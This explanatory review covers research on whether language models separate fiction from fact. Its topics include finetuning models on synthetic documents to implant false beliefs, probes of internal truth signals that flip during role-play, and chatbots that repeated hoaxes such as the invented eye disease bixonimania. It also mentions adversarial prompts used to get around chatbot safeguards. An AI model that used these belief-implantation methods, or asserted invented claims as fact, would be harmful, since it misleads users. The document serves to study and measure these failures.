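The researchers used two sets of names, each with 24 fictional and 24 real ones. In one set, the fictional names were well known, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader. For the other, the researchers invented names, such as orrenite for a mineral. Every fictional name had a real counterpart of the same type (Eton College for Hogwarts, olivine for orrenite), so a model couldn't do well by treating, say, all minerals as real. The table shows the average probability of being real.

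| Model | Known fictions | Their real counterparts | Invented names | Their real counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.008 | 0.946 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | 0.063 | 0.988 | 0.343 | 0.963 |
| Finetuned on many claims, each stated in the prompt | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.116 | 0.958 |

The second row is an average over 25 models, each finetuned on 10,000 synthetic documents about a different false claim. After finetuning, the models accepted unrelated invented names much more readily, while their confidence in real things hardly changed. The average of 0.343 could come from either belief in a third of the invented names or moderate doubt about most of them.

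The third row is for one model finetuned on documents about roughly 1,000 claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt each time. This model kept the distinction better, perhaps because a model that can read a claim in the prompt doesn't have to change as much of what it accepts elsewhere.

The original model could not have learned from any training document that orrenite was made up, so its 0.008 for invented names suggests that it treats unfamiliar names, or at least names that sound invented, as fictional by default. This default can't explain the result for Hogwarts, a very familiar name, so the model must have learned that Hogwarts is fictional.

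Sutradhar and Roger took their measure from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which used 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 made-up names and seven wordings. Nutter and colleagues finetuned models on documents about an AI system that was built by an invented company, Nexus Research, and had an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. After finetuning, Qwen3-14B's probability that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% to 55%, and its probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%. They call this rise "reality drift" and also found it in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

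These figures are far higher than Sutradhar and Roger's 0.063 for known fictions. The two studies used different models, documents and wordings, so the reason is unclear.

A probability of 55% also doesn't mean that the model would tell a user that Harry Potter was real, because the measure often compared two unlikely words. For four of the seven wordings, "real" and "fictional" together typically had less than 5% of the probability. Nutter and colleagues also sampled longer replies from the model and had another model judge whether each reply treated the thing as real. On this test, the finetuned Qwen model separated real things from famous fictions by 68 percentage points, rather than 39, but from newly invented things by only 40, rather than 32. Both studies suggest that finetuning harms a model's judgement of new inventions more than its judgement of famous fictions.

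Finetuning can also change how a model judges its training documents. Slocum and colleagues asked finetuned Llama models to rate how machine-made these documents looked. The models rated documents on the subject they were finetuned on as more realistic than the original Llama did, and sometimes as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

The drift depends heavily on when a model is trained on the documents. Nutter and colleagues mixed theirs with ordinary web text, trained a base model on the mixture, and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The average probability it gave that unrelated made-up names were real was only 5 percentage points higher than that of a comparison model that had never seen the documents. But it still gave a probability of about 95% that the documents' own invented company and AI system were real, compared with 53% for the comparison model. Later post-training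 seems to have protected the model's general sense of what is real without correcting what the documents taught it.

Developers can get part of this benefit without repeating post-training. Nutter and colleagues trained a set of weight changes on the base model and then added them to the finished chatbot, a method they call grafting. With grafting, Qwen's figure for Harry Potter was 25% instead of 55%.

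### Why models know that famous fictions are fictional

Labelling a new text as fictional rarely teaches a model that it is. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model finetuned on documents labelled as fictional treated their claims as true more than 97% of the time, compared with 12% before finetuning. Yet the original Qwen3-8B was almost certain that Hogwarts was fictional, even though a typical page of a Harry Potter novel has no such label. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader quoted the objection that if models neglect these labels, they should "really struggle to tell fiction from fact".

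One of the researchers replied that many other documents describe Harry Potter as fiction. Such commentary is good evidence of whether a text is meant as fact, and the finetuning results suggest why it might work better than a label. When Mayne and colleagues surrounded every mention of a false claim with sentences denying it, models still learned the claim. But when the documents put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. An encyclopedia entry that calls Harry Potter a fictional wizard likewise identifies him as fictional in the same sentence that names him.

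Commentary also has to outweigh the story itself. The researcher described an experiment in which half the documents supported a claim and half directly denied it. Belief in the more absurd claims ended near zero. This gives some support to the commentary explanation, but the result is unpublished and was recalled from memory, and it apparently didn't hold as well for more plausible claims, the kind most realistic novels contain.

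Models may instead treat a claim as fiction partly because it is implausible. Another commenter had finetuned Kimi K2.5 on documents about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. Although nothing labelled the documents as fictional, the model often recalled the earthquake while reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as part of the film *San Andreas*. The commenter suggested that models need a familiar fictional setting into which they can fit a claim, and such a setting is easier to find for wizards than for an invented Olympic result.

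This can't be the whole explanation, because many fictional characters are plausible. Nutter and colleagues' list included Elizabeth Bennet, the English gentleman's daughter in *Pride and Prejudice*, and Atticus Finch, the Alabama lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The original Qwen3-14B rated both more likely to be fictional than real. It must have learned their status from the novels' style, titles and authors, or from what other people wrote about them.

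An author's name might be enough to reduce a model's belief in a document if the model already associates the name with fiction. The online note *gabeorosan's Shortform* reported that attributing false documents to a known fiction writer reduced belief more than calling them false. But the experiment covered only one claim, and after a reader's criticism gabeorosan agreed that the result came largely from differences in phrasing.

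Pretraining may also differ from finetuning in ways unrelated to commentary. It mixes each novel with many other kinds of text, whereas the finetuning experiments repeat one claim thousands of times. Some readers of *Negation Neglect* suspected that finetuning with adapters caused the effect. Mayne and colleagues got similar results with adapters of several sizes. Nutter and colleagues trained all the weights of a base model, and it still learned to treat the invented company as real. A model can therefore learn an invention as fact without adapters, though Nutter and colleagues' documents had no fiction labels.

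Retracted scientific papers may offer a test outside the laboratory, because journals often leave the text online with a short notice at the top. In rough early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted finding but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it. The model had evidently learned both the finding and the retraction without connecting them. However, its training data may also have included copies from before the retraction, which had no notice, so these cases may not show a notice failing in the way that a fiction label does.

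A better test would compare models trained with and without the commentary. Researchers could choose several hundred realistic but little-known novels and pretrain two models on the same number of copies of each. Only the first model's data would also include reviews, catalogue entries and discussions of the novels. They would then ask both models plain questions about the novels' characters and events, such as whether a certain flood really happened. If commentary helps models recognise fiction, the second model should treat more of the events as real. If both models treat the events as fictional, the novels' own wording, or what the models learned from other fiction, must be enough.

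The researchers would also need to confirm that each model remembered the plots, because a model that had not encountered a character might label the character fictional by default, as Qwen did with orrenite. In addition, they would need to give the first model commentary on only half of the novels. If it then recognised the other half as fictional too, it would have learned from the commentary how to recognise fiction in general, rather than memorising the status of particular books. The models could be small, and a single pair of training runs could cover hundreds of novels.

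### Truth in a story and truth in the world

A model may make distinctions internally that don't appear in its answers, so researchers also train probes on its activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates two groups of examples. It doesn't show what that information is about or whether the model uses it.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical judgements and facts within stories, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for each kind and tested them on the others. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on all five.

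A probe trained only on facts about the real world could therefore tell what happens in *The Lord of the Rings* from what doesn't. This makes sense, since a model needs to know about Frodo's journey to predict plot summaries, but it means that a statement the probe labels as true need not be true of the real world. A developer who used such a probe to catch a chatbot presenting fiction as fact might find that it labeled any correctly remembered story detail as true. The experiment didn't compare the story facts directly with real ones, so the model may also have a separate signal for what is real.

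Nutter and colleagues came closer to testing for such a signal. They trained probes on unrelated factual statements, then applied them to statements that something exists. In the original Qwen3-14B, the probes gave an average probability of 76% for real things and 45% for made-up ones. After finetuning, the averages were 60% and 50%. Both the probes and the model's answers suggest that the distinction had weakened, but the probe results changed mainly because the average for real things fell, while the answers changed mainly because the model accepted more made-up things as real.

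Finding a signal in a model's activations does not show that the model relies on it. Ying and colleagues found one direction that separated true from false statements in all their datasets, but pushing the activations along it made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers. Directions specific to one kind of truth were more useful for steering the model towards correct answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that such directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and fail when it has to work something out in several steps.

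*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models on statements from known fiction and on unfamiliar "synthetic" statements, about things that exist in neither the world nor any story. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. One fictional statement was "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. One synthetic statement was "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

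In the probing half of the study, the researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled either the fictional or the synthetic statements as true, trained a new probe, and counted the real truths it no longer classified as true. The model stayed the same, so the differences between the probes show how its activations for invented statements are arranged relative to those for true and false ones. In the other half, the researchers put 100 of the fictional or synthetic statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real truth was true, false or neither.

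The synthetic statements generally disturbed the classifications more than the fictional ones did, especially in the prompting tests, where models often stopped classifying as true more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. This fits the tests with Hogwarts and orrenite, in which models handled familiar fictions better than unfamiliar inventions. But a prompt with 100 statements about places such as Norminsk is very strange, and a model may answer "neither" afterwards because the prompt makes further nonsense likely, without any lasting change in how it would otherwise classify statements. The researchers also couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they judged familiarity by how well known a story was.

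Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions of certainty that match the available evidence, as people do with "might" and "must". The models did so only to a limited extent and not robustly. Despite its title, the study examines how models express uncertainty, not whether they recognise fiction. The two abilities are related, since someone who says "there may have been a flood" asserts less than someone who says "there was a flood".

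### When the model is playing a part

A model's internal signs of truth can also reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, yes-or-no questions about basic science and trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few examples, the probe classified most wrong answers as right and most right ones as wrong.

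That probe might have been tracking which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new one on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations. The new probe could not succeed by tracking the expected answer, because on opposite day that answer was false.

They then used this probe on two longer conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions during both conversations, but its classifications reversed on questions about the conversations' subjects. After the first conversation, for example, it classified the claim that the model has subjective experiences as factual. The accuracy of the model's own answers to questions about chakras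 fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues had pasted in these conversations as though Gemma had taken part, but Gemma had written none of them, and some were by another model. In a third script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the probe's results shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was playing each role in turn rather than changing its beliefs.

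Stories had much less effect. In one conversation, a user asks for a science fiction story and the model replies with one about a civilisation inside the sun. The probe's results on questions related to the story hardly changed. A story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversation on the same subject did.

So Gemma can read a clearly fictional story in the prompt without treating it as fact, whereas first-person role-play changes what its activations seem to represent as true. However, the stories differed from the conversations both in being openly fictional and in having the model appear as an author rather than as the speaker. Testing a role-play that the user has announced as the script of a play would help to show which difference matters. The probe should keep working if the open pretence matters,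 but reverse again if speaking in the first person does.

The reversal was strongest in the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, and almost absent in one with 4 billion. The study covered only a few conversations, and the researchers measured the activations after supplying an answer, so they couldn't show that the signal had caused the model's replies. Ying and colleagues found that when they prompted a different model to pretend to be a dishonest person, probes trained on ordinary truths could barely detect which of its statements went against that instruction. A probe that works on plain questions may therefore fail in role-play, where a developer may most want to know what the model internally represents as true.

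### Irony

Opposite day resembles a very crude form of irony. Gemma usually followed the instruction, answering only 12% of the general questions correctly, compared with 99% normally. Writers who use irony seldom announce it, though, so a model has to detect it before it can infer what they think.

The satire tests that use headlines and Reddit posts mostly measure whether a model detects the satire. A model could label a headline as satirical because of its style and still fail to identify which politician it mocks, or why. Asking what the writer believes would be a harder test. The results would also need a human baseline on the same texts. People often miss irony too, so a model that is right 80% of the time could do better or worse than a typical reader.

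A perfect score would show that a model can recognise irony in a prompt, but not that it learned correctly from ironic training text. Mayne and colleagues measured a similar gap for explicit denials. A large Qwen model accepted false claims only 15% of the time when documents with warnings were in its prompt, but 89% of the time after finetuning on the same documents. Finetuning on ironic text could have a similar effect, since irony usually has neither an explicit warning nor a word such as "not" next to the claim. But the signs of irony often run through the whole text rather than appearing in a separate label, which might make a model less likely to learn the claim without them.

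Researchers could test whether finetuning on sarcasm teaches a model the literal claim. They would invent a town's new bus timetable and write several thousand sarcastic posts praising it, such as one thanking the council for the chance to watch the sun rise and set from the same bus stop. After checking that the model recognised the sarcasm when shown the posts in a prompt, they would finetune one copy on them and another on sincere praise. If both copies later described the timetable as a success, the first would have learned the literal claim from posts that the original model could tell were sarcastic.

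## Jokes and hoaxes that deployed systems repeated as fact

### Training or search

A chatbot can pick up a joke in two ways. The model may have learned it in training, in which case the weights store the claim, usually without its source. Or the system may have found the joke in a web search and put it in the prompt, where the model treated it as fact.

How to correct the answer depends on whether the joke came from search or from the model's weights. Removing the page from the search results can change the answer the same day, but a joke in the weights stays there until the developer trains the model again. A text labelled as invented should also be less likely to mislead a model through search than through training, because models mostly take such labels into account in a prompt but disregard them in finetuning.

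The simplest way to tell whether a joke came from search or from training is to repeat the question with search turned off. If the joke disappears from the answer, it probably came from search, and if it remains, the model has probably learned it. However, a model may also describe any medical-sounding name as a rare condition, which a tester can check by asking about a similar name that nobody has published. Details that a model could hardly guess, such as an exact prevalence, also suggest that it learned the joke.

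A model can't have learned a text during training if the text appeared after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data. An older text could have come from training or search. Links under an answer suggest search but don't prove it, since a system can attach a page to a claim that the model would have made anyway.

### An invented eye condition

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show students how text gets from the web into language models. The team published two blog posts and then two papers on a preprint server, a site that hosts papers before peer review.

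The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April under the name of an invented lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which roughly means "lying loser". It describes a program that detects the condition with 92% accuracy, a result described as impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements include a professor at Starfleet Academy, the funding is credited to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and one reference is marked as fictional. The other paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Readers need more knowledge to spot some of the other clues. Both papers place blue light between 500 and 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red, and the May paper mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that has only six numbered types.

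These papers have elements of both a hoax, which feigns assertion and is meant to fool its readers, and satire, which at least some readers must see through. Osmanovic Thunström wanted them to look credible to a machine and to a careless reader, but expected the jokes to stop anyone who read on. Neither abstract says that the paper is made up, so a search system that retrieved only the abstract would have given the model what looked like an ordinary medical summary.

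Chatbots soon described bixonimania, the invented condition, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays the answers that *Nature* published in its report on the hoax. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and others were about eyelid colour and blue light.

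The April answers almost certainly came from search. The first paper appeared on 26 April, so any answer from that month came either before the paper, when only the blog posts existed, or within four days after it. That is too little time to collect the text, train a model on it and release it. Training alone took about 56 days for the larger Olmo 3 model.

Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training, particularly on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use as training data, though the interview also mentions live search. Training could explain later answers, since by 2025 companies could have trained new models on the hoax. But the team had posted only four documents, and Slocum and colleagues usually needed at least 2,000 to implant a false claim. A new name may need fewer, because nothing in the model's earlier training data contradicts it. Without a record of the same questions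 asked with search off, nobody can tell how much training contributed.

According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, the AI search engine Perplexity told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had bixonimania. The April paper gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000, so either Perplexity or the article garbled the figure. But a model could hardly have guessed that number, so it evidently comes from the hoax. The same article describes a study of 20 language models, which elaborated on false medical information more often when it was formatted like a clinical paper or a hospital discharge note than when it looked like a social media post. Models seem to treat clinical style as a sign that a text is meant as true, which is usually reasonable, but the hoax had copied that style.

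People who described their symptoms without naming bixonimania were less likely to be told about it. When Osmanovic Thunström tried this early on, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after those were ruled out and the conversation turned to screen time and blue light.

Human researchers repeated the hoax too. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and add that research on its mechanism is under way.

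That sentence is an ordinary assertion by people who are responsible for it. A language model that recognised every joke in the preprints and never learned from jokes could still have learned about bixonimania from this article. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. That is plausible, but nobody compared their answers before and after the article appeared with everything else held constant.

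The journal retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* had asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which identifies three irrelevant references in the article, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". That same month, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it said that the condition was real. The change could have come from different search results, the wording of the question, a new version of the model or randomness in how models choose words. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a system would usually say. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

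*Nature* published its report on 7 April 2026. The physician Kumar (2026) writes in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* that many commercial models then "immediately updated their database" and began to call bixonimania a fictional disease. Such a quick correction more likely came from search, which could now find the *Nature* report, than from new training. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the May paper, credited to the invented Izgubljenovic and colleagues, because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content".

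A chatbot with search should now answer correctly that bixonimania is invented, since its results will include many articles and a Wikipedia page about the hoax. Newer models may also have learned this from the coverage, just as models learn from commentary that Hogwarts is fictional. Bixonimania is therefore no longer a good test of whether a chatbot can recognise a hoax that nobody has exposed.

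Researchers could still use older models to find out what training contributed. They would turn search off and question models whose training data ended before March 2024, between the hoax and its exposure, or after the exposure. If only the middle group described pink eyelids and blue light as features of a real disease, those models must have learned the hoax from the preprints, the blog posts or texts that cited them.

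### Glue on pizza and a daily rock

In May 2024, soon after Google began showing AI Overviews (machine-written summaries above its search results), users shared screenshots of absurd advice. One overview recommended glue to stop cheese from sliding off pizza, and another recommended eating at least one small rock per day. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, traces the glue advice to a Reddit user's joke and the rock advice to an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

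Both texts were old enough that they could have been in a model's training data, so their dates don't show whether the system drew on training data or search results. Google's own explanation suggests search results. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote at the end of that month that before the screenshots spread, hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and that very few web pages address the question seriously. The overview had linked to a copy of the *Onion* article on the website of a geological software company.

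The copy had lost the best evidence that it was satire. Readers on *The Onion*'s own site know from the name that an article is a joke, but on a geology company's site they would expect it to be serious. The company's staff presumably found the article funny and expected visitors to get the joke. The Reddit comment also depended on context, since people reading the thread could see that the suggestion was ridiculous and that other users were joking too.

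When an overview restates a satirical page as advice, most readers will take the satirist's sentence as an assertion by Google. A list of search results, by contrast, shows users that the page exists and where it comes from. The defence that the system did its job by finding a relevant page, and that the page was at fault, overlooks this difference. Sarkar calls this the "garbage in, garbage out" defence and objects that it only moves the error somewhere else.

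Google responded by limiting the use of satire and humour in AI Overviews, relying less on forum posts that could mislead, and trying not to show overviews for nonsensical questions. These changes target search and source selection, which would make sense if the model took the jokes from its search results rather than from its training data.

Google's AI summaries continued to make other kinds of mistakes. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran searches with screenshots from misleading videos, supposedly of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, an air crash and other events. For at least ten of the clips, the overview didn't recognise that something was wrong. These were false claims rather than jokes, so the results don't show whether Google's restrictions on satire worked.

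### How often it happens

An incident shows that a system can repeat a joke as fact, but not how often it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search engine writes ten million summaries a day and one in a million repeats a joke. Those ten summaries a day could lead to weeks of embarrassing news coverage, although a typical user might never see one. A much less reliable system with few users might get no coverage.

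Collections of incidents have the same limitation. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) records the bixonimania case in a database of AI incidents, but does not give the number of users who asked about the condition. The nursing website says in its headline that ChatGPT diagnosed it "to thousands", but the article gives no count to support this. Full Fact (2026) investigated fake content and false claims online more broadly, and found that multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on the claims. Calculating a rate from such findings would require dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of answers checked.

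The incidents that become famous are also unusual. Sarkar argues that people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want a ridiculous reply to share. Once the example had spread, probably nobody who repeated the question needed advice. Even a complete log of wrong answers would therefore partly measure how many people were trying to get them.

Plausible errors are less likely to be reported because they are less fun to share and harder to notice. Sarkar acknowledges that subtler mistakes, which the essay does not analyse, may carry a higher risk of misleading people. Bixonimania, an invented disease, is one example. *Nature* reported on it two years after the first chatbot answers, and the person who knew where to look was the one who had invented it. Published incidents may therefore exaggerate how often chatbots repeat absurd jokes and miss many credible hoaxes.

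Systematic tests avoid some of these problems by choosing the questions in advance. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests ten chatbots on false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that the chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025. The share of questions they didn't answer had fallen from 31% to zero in a year. NewsGuard attributes this to the spread of live search, but it didn't test the same chatbots with search on and off, so other changes to the models may have contributed. The figures also imply that correct answers became more common, because refusals fell by 31 percentage points while repeated falsehoods rose by only about 17.

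Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard asked about each of ten false claims in three ways: neutrally, in words that assumed the claim was true, and with a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Two-thirds of the prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, so the 35% is not an estimate of what ordinary users see. Each chatbot received only 30 prompts, and the rates that The Decoder lists represent small numbers of false answers: three for Claude (10%), five for Gemini (16.67%), twelve for ChatGPT (40%) and seventeen for Inflection's chatbot (56.67%). Chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between Claude and Inflection's chatbot.

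A test a year later, with different questions, had better results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by other countries, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. NewsGuard and the US radio network NPR wrote the 30 questions, basing them on falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Many of these claims were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so the test mainly shows how well the systems judge what they find through search. The gap between chatbots and summaries suggests that web access alone doesn't determine the result. The chatbots may have read more pages or spent more computation comparing them.

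All these tests concern false claims that people wanted readers to believe, so their results could overstate or understate how often systems repeat satire as fact. Satire often appears on a site known for it, which gives a model a clue that propaganda lacks. But fact-checkers have less reason to rebut an obvious joke, so a search may find the joke and no correction.

A test of whether chatbots repeat satire as fact would need a random sample of satirical articles rather than the ones that have already fooled a chatbot. Researchers would ask about each article's claims in neutral words, as if they had heard them second-hand, first with search on and then with it off. They would include true news stories that sound just as strange, because otherwise a chatbot that dismissed every odd claim would get a perfect score. They would also need to include satirical articles that other sites had copied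 without naming the satirist, like the one about eating rocks.
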